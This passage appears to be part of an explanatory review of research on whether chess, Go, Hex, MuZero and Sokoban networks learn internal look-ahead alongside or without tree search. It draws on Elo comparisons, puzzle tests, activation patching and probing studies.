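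This offers another way to read the test on composed problems. Suppose the policy head gives the only winning move a probability of 45%, that move leads to a 90% chance of winning, and every other move loses. A reader would say the network has solved the problem, but the formula gives a winning chance of 0.45 × 0.90, or about 40%. So a 40% estimate doesn't show that the network chose the winning move without representing what comes next.

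Leela's value head gives something closer to an average over the moves its policy might play, including the bad ones. A player who had worked out the win would instead value the position by its best move, because that is the move they would play. In this respect the reader was right that the network has no point at which it finds the win and then evaluates the position as won. Look-ahead raises the probability of one move but doesn't determine the evaluation of the whole position.

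### What the tree search repairs

In a match, the policy head only guides which positions the tree search examines. Sandmann and colleagues therefore also ran the full engine on the puzzles, with different limits on the number of positions searched. They compared the normal network with a version whose policy came from layer 13.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
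|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a limit of one position, the engine plays the policy's first choice, so the normal network solves none of these puzzles by definition. With a limit of eight, it solves more than half. Once the search tries the right move, the value head usually evaluates the new position well, so the search visits it more.

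With the final layer, the engine therefore has to search more positions to find the solutions, but it can still find most of them. The normal policy needs 128 positions to reach 92%, while the layer 13 policy reaches 86% with only 32. The final layer helps on the puzzles that the normal network already solves, but a little more search removes nearly all of that advantage. The layer 13 policy solves 76.7% of those puzzles with one position and 98.6% with eight.

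The training search failed to put the right move first in only 49 of the forgotten puzzles. In most of those 49, the value head wrongly rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search rarely visited that position.

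## How well do these networks play without search?

In the comments on the 2019 theory, a co-author guessed that AlphaZero's network would play like an International Master without its tree search. A critic expected it to play very well, and better as networks grew. Both used playing strength as a clue to how much the network searches internally. Researchers have since measured the strength of several such networks and found that some play online blitz (fast chess) at a level few people reach.

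These networks choose a move in one of two ways. A policy agent runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. A value agent runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the lowest value for the opponent. Only the policy agent relies on the network for all of its lookahead, because the value agent also uses a hand-written search that is one move deep. People describe both as playing without search.

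### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

The best-known search-free player comes from DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations.

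Stockfish gives its evaluations in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of $c$ into a chance of winning:

$$\text{win \%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A one-pawn advantage becomes 59%, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. The range from 0% to 100% was divided into 128 equal bins, and the network was trained to predict the right bin.

They compared three training targets:

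- Action value: the network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's evaluation of that move. To play, it runs once for each legal move, and the agent picks the highest prediction.
- State value: the network receives only a position and predicts its evaluation. It plays as a value agent.
- Behavioural cloning: the network receives a position and predicts Stockfish's best move. It plays as a policy agent.

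In tests with small networks trained on the same games, the action-value network was 492 Elo points stronger than the cloning network, and the state-value network was 257 points stronger. But a position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network had about 30 times as many training examples. When all three had the same number of examples, the two value networks were about equally strong, and both were about 250 points ahead of cloning. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning does worse because its training target includes only the top move. Leela's policy head doesn't have this handicap because it learns from the visit shares of all the moves.

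The three main networks predict action values, so they resemble a DQN agent. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a DQN agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

The 270-million-parameter network plays well without search. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

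However, this network is search-free only when it plays. All of its training targets came from Stockfish searches, so it learned to predict in a forward pass what Stockfish had found by looking ahead. Leela's policy head also learned to imitate a search, though a different one. Neither network shows how well a network trained without any search would play.

The network's imitation of Stockfish is also incomplete. In a tournament between the programs, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move was rated 412 points higher than the network. A player with that advantage should score about 91% of the points.

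### Weaknesses of the DeepMind network

Some of the network's weaknesses come from its input and targets. Its input includes only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The programmers had to add a check for this.

The network also has trouble finishing games that it is winning. Its top bin includes every advantage of more than about 13 pawns as well as every forced mate. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network passed up a mate in three and played a move that led to a mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network followed through, but it has no memory of its earlier choices and may switch to a different winning plan every turn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed that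 they were winning. So the rating of 2895 includes some help from search in games that were already won.

The network's tactical mistakes are also evidence about look-ahead. Chess masters reviewed its games and found that a single tactical blunder decided most of its losses to other programs. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost a piece when the opponent advanced a pawn to g4. A player who looked two moves ahead might have seen this. The reviewers also described its style as aggressive, with frequent and sometimes unsound sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Leela's network, whose late layers favour safe moves.

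### Leela's networks without search

Leela's developers responded to an early version of the DeepMind work within weeks, on the project's blog (Lc0, 2024). They tested several Leela networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. As value agents, the newest networks solved clearly more puzzles than DeepMind's largest network. The newest, BT4, beat DeepMind's network even as a policy agent, with a single forward pass per move. The test was informal, and the developers had a stake in the result. They also took DeepMind's scores from the paper instead of running both networks on the same puzzles.

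A second post, Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), describes where the improvement came from. Playing from its policy alone, without search, BT4 is 270 Elo points stronger than T78, Leela's best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation. In a convolutional network, each step passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on a1 takes at least seven steps to reach h8. A transformer can connect the two squares in a single step. That would help a network follow a line of moves across the board, but it would also help with recognising patterns of widely separated pieces.

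Two later papers tested Leela-style transformers against DeepMind's networks by having them play games. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained CF-240M, a network with 243 million parameters, on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. *Chessformer* (2026) tested Leela-CF, which has 191 million parameters and also learned from stored games. Both papers, like Ruoss and colleagues, set the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299, so the ratings in all three are roughly comparable, with margins of 10 to 40 points.

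| Network | Policy agent | Value agent | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela-CNN (convolutional) | 2096 | 2168 | – |
| CF-240M | 2347 | 2385 | – |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | – |

Leela-CF beats DeepMind's network while using about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Much of the reduction comes from running the network once instead of once for each legal move.

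The T82 network in the table is probably the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but its name, 15 blocks and width of 768 all match. If it is the same network, then the network with the best evidence of learned look-ahead plays about as well with a single pass as DeepMind's network does with one pass for every legal move.

The newest attempt to improve search-free play starts from Leela-CF. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that visit shares are an imperfect target for a network that will play without search, because it always plays its top move and reaches different positions from those in games played with search. They trained Leela-CF a little further through self-play without search, rewarding it for improving its chances of winning. To stop it from narrowing its choice of moves too early,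 they penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising.

After about 2,000 updates, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 points stronger. Miłosz and colleagues warn that part of this gain may be luck, because they picked the best result from many settings. A network that already imitates search well seems to gain little from brief training without search, but the experiment can't show what longer training would do.

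### Why the ratings don't fit on one scale

An Elo rating predicts results only among players in the same pool. If player A is rated $d$ points above player B, A's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the predictions. Each pool of players therefore needs a convention to fix its scale, and ratings from two pools are comparable only after their players have played many games against each other.

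DeepMind's largest network was rated 2895 on Lichess when it played only people and 2299 when it played mostly other programs. These ratings can't be on the same scale, because a 596-point gap would mean that the higher-rated player should score about 97% against the lower-rated one, and both ratings belong to the same network.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between the network's ratings against people and against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to lose its advantage. People and programs rarely play each other, so their rating scales may have diverged. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes that people miss.

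Changing the opponents can even change how the networks rank. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess transformer that follows prompts about how to play, tested DeepMind's three networks against Stockfish. Their ratings, from smallest to largest, were 2403, 2584 and 2505, so the middle network rated higher than the largest. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, the ratings rose with size, from 2025 to 2259 to 2299. *CHSM8* also includes a network that rates 1890 against Stockfish but beats an opponent that rates 2001, so results against one program don't reliably predict results against another.

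*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings for two complete engines, 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from a list of computer chess results, next to 2895 for DeepMind's network. Subtracting would put the network 549 points behind Leela, or 1,145 points behind if we used its rating against programs instead. These differences are not very meaningful, because the list uses different opponents and much longer thinking times.

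For the same reason, we can't check the 2019 guess about International Master strength. That title depends on results in over-the-board tournaments, and none of these networks has played in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100. But Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for the same network, because online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

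### What the search still adds

Comparing a network with and without search in the same tournament avoids most of these problems. With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gains 693 points over its own policy agent and Leela's T82 gains 566. T82's puzzle score rises from 88.6% to 99.6%. The search takes about 116 milliseconds per move, compared with 4 for a single pass.

The first few search simulations matter most. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network with 6.3 million parameters in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. The network then played against Stockfish, using different amounts of search.

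| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy agent) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

These ratings belong to one network with fixed weights, so the whole gain of almost 1,600 points comes from code outside the network.

Ratings can't show how close either player is to perfect play, but this can be measured in small endgames because programs have solved every position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tablebases. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela's choices in endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a network from very early in training with a strong one from the same run.

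Adding up their results for six types of four-piece endgame gives these totals for about 20.6 million positions:

| Network | Mistakes by the policy agent | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Extra training reduced mistakes more than search did. The strong network makes fewer mistakes in a single pass than the weak one makes with 400 simulations. Search still helps the strong network, removing 98.5% of its mistakes.

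Search usually helps because the value head can correct the policy head. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy head gives a1 a slightly higher probability, 10.7% compared with 9.7% for g1. But the value head scores the position after g1 at 0.35 and the position after a1 at 0.01, so the search switches to g1 after a few simulations.

A bad evaluation can also mislead the search. In another position, the policy head ranks a winning pawn move first, but the value head rates the position after a drawing king move slightly higher. The search plays the king move with up to 1,600 simulations and settles on the pawn move only after about 2,700.

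### Trading a better network for more search

A developer can make an engine stronger by improving its network or by searching more. Braun measured this tradeoff by training small networks to imitate larger ones. One student network, 13 times smaller than its teacher, was 291 points weaker when both used 64 simulations. It needed 850 simulations, about 13 times as many, to catch up, so the two engines needed roughly the same amount of neural-network computation to play equally well. But growing the search tree also takes time, so the student could run only 186 simulations in the same time as the teacher, which left it 166 points behind.

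The 2019 suggestion assumes that a good search reduces the benefit of a capable network, and the evidence for this is mixed. Without search, Leela-CF's policy agent is 278 points stronger than the older Leela-CNN's. In *Chessformer*'s tests of both networks in the full engine with equal thinking time, the lead was only 105 to 112 points. Search seems to have made up for part of the older network's weakness. However, about half of those games were draws, which also limits how large a lead can get.

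Braun found the opposite with another student and teacher. The teacher led by 176 points when both used 25 simulations and by 258 when both used 250. A better policy head improves the choice of which moves to search, and a longer search can benefit more from that improvement.

The endgame results can support the view that search substitutes for a good network or the view that it complements one. Search removes far more mistakes from the weak network, about 1.9 million compared with 47,000 from the strong one, which makes it look like a substitute. But it removes a larger share of the strong network's mistakes, 98.5% compared with 91.7%, which makes it look like a complement. These comparisons measure the value of a better network, whatever makes it better, so they can't isolate the value of look-ahead inside it.

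### Does strong play show look-ahead?

Ruoss and colleagues' evidence shows that their network's outputs approximate Stockfish's evaluations in positions it has never seen, which rules out a stored table of answers. They go further and conclude that the network approximates Stockfish's search algorithm and is more than a "mere" statistical pattern recogniser. But it could be using a large collection of flexible heuristics instead, and they didn't examine its internal values to find out. Their results therefore show that something like the 2019 paper's DQN agent can play chess well, but not whether it had to learn a tree search to do so.

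One of their experiments does bear on this indirectly. If a network follows a line of moves one step at a time across its layers, it should need a certain number of layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The jump at eight layers fits this idea, but many kinds of complex pattern recognition also need depth. The lack of improvement after 16 layers is also hard to interpret, because the deeper networks had to be narrower to keep the same number of parameters. Four layers did worse than two, so something other than depth must also affect the results.

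Some of the most impressive search-free play is in positions where looking ahead is of little use. In a game against Stockfish, Leela defended a materially lost position by building a fortress, a setup that the opponent can't break through. Monroe and Chalmers gave the position to CF-240M, which assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that draws and 76.3% to a draw, probably because it recognised the structure. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself. Search has trouble with a fortress because every line leads to another position where the attacker has more material but has made no progress.

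Puzzle accuracy should be a better sign of look-ahead than general strength, but the two don't always improve together. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of Leela-CF on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. If puzzle accuracy measures look-ahead, a network can get better at looking ahead while getting much worse at chess. But puzzle training might have taught the network to expect a winning tactic in every position, which would raise its puzzle score and weaken its play in other positions.

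Its results on forced mates also fit both explanations. The original Leela-CF solves 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains part of the decline. If the rest of a mate in five is as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. A network that can look only a few moves ahead would show this decline, but so would one that relies on patterns if longer mates are rarer or more varied in its training games.

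Haque and colleagues' endgame results help separate the effect of a mate's length from the effect of its rarity. In endgames with a queen against a rook, the policy agent's error rate was highest for mate lengths that few positions have, whether the mates were short or long. With 400 simulations, the engine made mistakes only when the mate was far away. The errors with search were those we would expect from looking ahead, while the network's own errors looked more like the result of seeing too few examples. This counts against look-ahead as the main source of the network's skill in these endgames. However, the result may not carry over to transformers in middlegame tactics, because the network had the same kind of architecture as AlphaZero's and many of these mates are far longer than the seven moves that Cruz found in T82.

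The gap between a network and its full engine also doesn't show that the network fails to look ahead. A network that followed one or two lines correctly in a single pass would still lose to an engine that can follow many. The network's look-ahead may also be correct but not determine the move it plays, as in the forgotten puzzles.

The value agents, which add a hand-written search one move deep, are stronger than the policy head alone by 215 points for AlphaZero, 126 for T82 and 92 for Leela-CF. The policy head therefore doesn't take full account of how the same network's value head would rate the position after each move. But T82, though 566 points weaker than its full engine, still bases its present move on information about a future one in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues chose.

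## What did networks for Go, Hex and Atari learn alongside their search?

Jenner and colleagues' evidence for learned look-ahead comes from a single chess engine. Other researchers have studied networks that trained with a tree search in Go, the board game Hex and Atari video games. None of them repeated the chess experiments, so we can learn less from their results about look-ahead itself than about what a network takes over from a search, and when.

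### Reading a ladder in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

A ladder in Go is a forced chase. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends the group to get two, and the attacker reduces them to one again. The stones form a diagonal staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Whether the first move of a ladder is good can therefore depend on a stone at the other end of the board.

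Tree search is badly suited to reading ladders. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a post on a Go forum, xela separates what a policy network can recognize without search from what the search has to read out, which can take about 60 moves for one ladder. Each simulation adds one position to the tree, so the search needs at least 60 simulations down a single line to reach the end of a ladder that long. Hubinger suggested on AXRP that a network might still learn to search if the built-in search was the wrong kind for the task, and ladders are a plausible example.

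Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero, a Go program that closely copies AlphaGo Zero, was trained using searches of up to 1,600 simulations per move. Its largest network is convolutional, with 40 layers and 47 million parameters. The input shows only where the stones were over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, so the network has to work out everything about ladders itself.

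Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So the network's output from a single forward pass depends on a stone that would matter only many moves later.

To find out where this happens, Du used activation patching. Each layer of the network holds 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. Du patched some of these numbers from the board with a breaker into a run on the matching board without one, and measured

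$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}{L_{\text{breaker}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $L$ is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network behaved as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. So the network's judgement passes through a bottleneck of 1,805 numbers, although the computation is spread widely before and after it.

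### Is that look-ahead?

The result resembles the chess finding, except in how the two inputs differ. In the chess experiments, the important square was one where a piece *would* land, and it looked the same in both inputs. Du's two boards differ in the breaker, a stone already on the board, so channel 118 could be recording where that stone is relative to the ladder without representing any move of the chase.

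The timing also suggests that the network doesn't simulate the chase. In one of Du's examples, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the point where the attacker plays. It can travel at most two points per layer, which puts the breaker about seven or eight points away. A ladder takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so the chase would reach the breaker after roughly 30 moves. In the first five layers, information can pass between neighbouring points only about ten times, too few to play out the chase one move at a time. A signal that spreads diagonally from the breaker would be fast enough.

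Du also found that channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely changed. The channel may mark a stone's influence along a diagonal, which later layers use only if they detect a ladder. The network also has a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions, because nothing in its architecture reflects the symmetry of the board.

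The network judged ladders much less accurately when the staircase on the board was shorter or longer than usual. A longer staircase often leaves less of the chase to work out, so a network that followed the moves should not do worse on it. Du attributes the problem to training, where long staircases hardly ever appeared because players rarely play ladders out. We would expect a learned shortcut to fail on positions that were rare in training.

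A Go expert who commented on Du's post described a similar weakness in how these networks count. In some positions, Leela Zero fails to notice that a large group is one move from capture. The expert concluded that such networks build heuristics on top of other heuristics, which fail in rare cases.

In the same comments, the expert discusses an attack on KataGo, another strong Go program, that uses groups forming a ring. The expert suspects that the network counts a group's eyes (enclosed empty points, two of which make a group safe) by passing partial counts from stone to stone. Around a ring, it could count the same eye repeatedly and so evaluate a doomed group as safe. If so, the network has learned a step-by-step procedure, but one that counts features of the current board instead of exploring future moves.

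### KataGo gets the ladder from hand-written code

Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because hand-written code already works out ladders for KataGo's network and marks, in its input, the moves that would catch the opponent in one. The input also includes the number of liberties at each point. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that game-specific inputs significantly improve learning, even though AlphaZero succeeded without them.

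The ladder code substitutes for learned lookahead more directly than AlphaZero's tree search does. A tree search corrects the network's mistakes only after the forward pass, so it doesn't lower the policy loss. Because the ladder code runs before the forward pass, the network can copy its answer and get a low loss on ladder moves, so it gains little from learning to read ladders itself.

Whether KataGo's network learned to read ladders anyway seems to be an open question. Researchers could test this by erasing the ladder marks from the input and checking whether the network still detects a breaker. Du thought comparing the mechanisms in the two networks would be very interesting, but did not do it. If KataGo's network could not detect breakers without the marks, built-in code would have taken the place of one learned skill, but that result would not apply directly to code that runs after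 the network.

KataGo's network is also trained to predict a future move. It learns to predict how the search divides its visits among the possible moves, both for the current turn and for the opponent's next turn. Wu gave the second target a weight of 0.15 and found a modest but clear benefit. To predict the opponent's reply, the network must hold some information about it. KataGo never uses this prediction when it plays, and nobody has tested whether the network's choice of the current move depends on that information.

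Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained probes to predict which Go terms human commentators would use about a position. The probes worked on both a network trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by imitation, so finding Go concepts in a network doesn't show that it learned them from its own search. It also doesn't show that the network looks ahead, because most of these terms can describe the present board.

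### In Hex, the search uses a concept first

Hex can help show how a network's knowledge develops during training. Two players place stones on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Stones never move, and a game can't end in a draw.

New Hex players soon learn about the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them, each of which touches both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The connection depends on future moves, but a player can recognise a bridge from its shape without thinking about those moves.

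In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program that another researcher had already trained to play on a 9×9 board. They took copies of its network from about 20 points in that training and tested each copy in two ways.

The first test used linear probes to check whether a concept could be detected from a layer's internal values. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 artificial boards, trained the probes on about 2,000 of them and tested them on the rest. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex shapes, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the network has learned about Hex in particular.

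The second test checked whether the program could use the concept. For each concept, the researchers built 100 boards on which the opponent was about to win and the program could win only by answering each threat correctly. They scored the tree search and the policy head separately.

The search began to pass these tests before the policy head did. Test performance also started to improve before probe performance did, though both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network learns them as it trains to match the search's output.

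The researchers point out that the value head might instead have learned to recognise a bridge from the results of games, and the search could then have used its evaluations. But the boards give the search an advantage, because answering an immediate threat takes only a few moves of look-ahead. The comparison with the probes is also rough, because the researchers counted a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement in both tests, and a 5% rise may mean something different in each.

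Still, the order fits the training method described earlier better than a simple division of labour between network and search. If the network had not learned bridges because the search could already handle them, the probes should not have found them in the network later. Instead, the network learned what the search had found through its training target.

The network was less reliable with concepts that hardly affect the result. A dead cell can't change who wins, no matter who fills it, so playing there wastes a move. At the end of training, the program still played such moves in about a quarter of the tests. Its training gives the same reward for a quick win as for a slow one, so wasting moves in a game that is already won doesn't reduce the reward.

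Lovering and colleagues also found that the same shape shows up in different layers depending on the rest of the board. They call a concept short-term if the shape already connects to both sides of the board, so that using it wins at once, and long-term if more connections are needed. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that recognising an immediate win takes more information from across the board, and so more layers, or that short-term concepts sit near the output because they directly determine the move. The difference doesn't mean that the middle layers look further ahead.

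The study did not test whether changing the network's internal values would change its moves. It therefore shows that the concepts are present and that the program can use them, but not that the encoding found by the probes produces the right moves.

### MuZero's three learned functions

With MuZero, the boundary between network and search moves. AlphaZero's search uses the real rules to work out the position after each move, whereas MuZero's search has to ask the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues split the network into three functions:

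$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The first function, $h$, turns what the program has observed so far, such as a board or recent video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the predicted reward. The third, $f$, predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's two heads do from a position.

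To examine a line of three moves, the search encodes the real position once, applies $g$ three times, and evaluates the result with $f$. It never receives the board that the three moves would produce.

Training prepares the network for this by unrolling it, usually for about five steps. The program takes a position from a past game, encodes it, and applies $g$ with the actions that actually followed. At every step, it compares the predictions with what happened:

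$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, and the three $\ell$ terms measure the errors in the policy, value and reward. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits each move received in the search that the program ran $k$ moves later. The value target $z_{t+k}$ is the game result or an estimate of future reward, and the reward target $u_{t+k}$ is the reward received. The loss also includes a penalty on large weights.

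With five steps, the network has to use the present position and the next five moves to predict what a search will recommend after those moves. The hidden state only has to support correct predictions, because no term in the loss trains it to match the real board.

MuZero therefore tests the 2019 suggestion differently from AlphaZero or Leela. Its programmers require the network to represent the consequences of future moves, but they also wrote the search that decides which moves to try and how to compare the results. The step function receives each move as an input, whereas Leela's chess network has to find the later moves itself in a single pass. Finding future positions in MuZero's hidden states is therefore not evidence that learned look-ahead arose on its own. Researchers would have to show that $h$ and $f$ alone, with no steps in between, use future moves to choose the present one.

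The design still shows that built-in search can add to what a network must learn. The encoded state $s^0$ has to contain everything needed for the next five predictions, so training rewards the network for storing information about the future before the search begins.

### How accurate is the learned model?

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They added a decoder that turns each hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength, but it meant that these networks were trained to keep enough information to redraw the board or screen, which ordinary MuZero networks are not.

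In the two board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the ball was missing even before the first step.

The learned model also doesn't fully enforce the rules. In one Gomoku search, the tree included moves onto occupied points and moves after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had won, but the value still favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after a game ended.

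MuZero can play well with such a model partly because its search averages many values. If a move's true value is $\mu$ and each evaluation has an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ evaluations is

$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave much smaller errors than a single step, probably because the network overestimates some positions and underestimates others. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, for example, average to zero. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that most of the errors there have the same sign and so don't cancel, just as four errors of +0.2 still average +0.2.

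More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the search then depended on long chains of inaccurate predictions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) asked whether MuZero's learned model can help the search improve on what the program already does. They trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: Breakout, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. For many sequences of actions, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the actual total.

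Short predictions were almost perfect, but errors grew with each step and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the program learned later. This limits how much a search can discover, because the model is least reliable about behaviour that the program hasn't tried.

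He and colleagues then tested the search. To isolate the model, they replaced the value predictions with random sequences of actions simulated in the model. They also ran versions that gave every action the same starting probability instead of using the policy network's probabilities.

Without the policy's guidance, search in the learned model worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than search with the real rules. It failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With guidance, search did better than the policy network alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. Normal MuZero, which keeps its value predictions, did better with search than without in all three.

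In AlphaZero, the policy head speeds up the search by directing it to promising moves. In MuZero, He and colleagues conclude, the policy head also keeps the search among actions that the model can predict accurately. They suspect the learned model helps mainly by giving the program a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it find new behaviour through planning. If they are right, unrolling the model during training may matter more than searching with it during play.

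### Search in training and search in play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero benefits from each of its three uses of search: producing training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves when the finished program is tested. They switched these uses off separately in eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, two Atari games, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained each version ten times per task.

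| Version | Training targets | Moves in training | Moves in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step ahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

The scale runs from an untrained network at 0% to full MuZero at 100%. In the first three versions, the network plays without search when tested, so the gains over One-Step come entirely from better training. Search improves training about equally by giving the network better targets and by leading it into more useful situations.

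Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search contributes most during training. He and colleagues report that, in most of that study's tasks, searching at test time did little better than the policy network alone, even with many simulations. One explanation they offer is that the network had already learned the best policy, which left the search nothing to improve.

In most of the tasks, removing the search didn't hurt performance much, which suggests that the networks didn't depend on it for the hard part of each task. But many of the tasks may not need much look-ahead. Hamrick and colleagues found that a search only two steps deep did surprisingly well, even in Go, and that more complex search helped only in the hardest reasoning tasks. In chess, where exact sequences of moves matter more, Leela's network is much weaker without its search.

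## Do networks given less search look ahead more?

The weak reading of the 2019 suggestion compares a network trained with a built-in search to a similar network trained without one. Leela's network is an example of only the first kind. For the second, researchers have studied networks that never had a search, trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Stockfish is at the opposite extreme, because its developers have left positions with pending captures out of its network's training and rely on the search to handle them. If the weak reading is right, look-ahead should be strongest in the Sokoban networks and weakest in Stockfish's.

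### An agent with no search at all

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play this game without a tree search, a simulator or a learned model of the rules. The agent received a reward for finishing a level, a smaller one for each box it put on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Training made the agent more likely to repeat choices that led to more reward, without ever showing it which move a search would have recommended.

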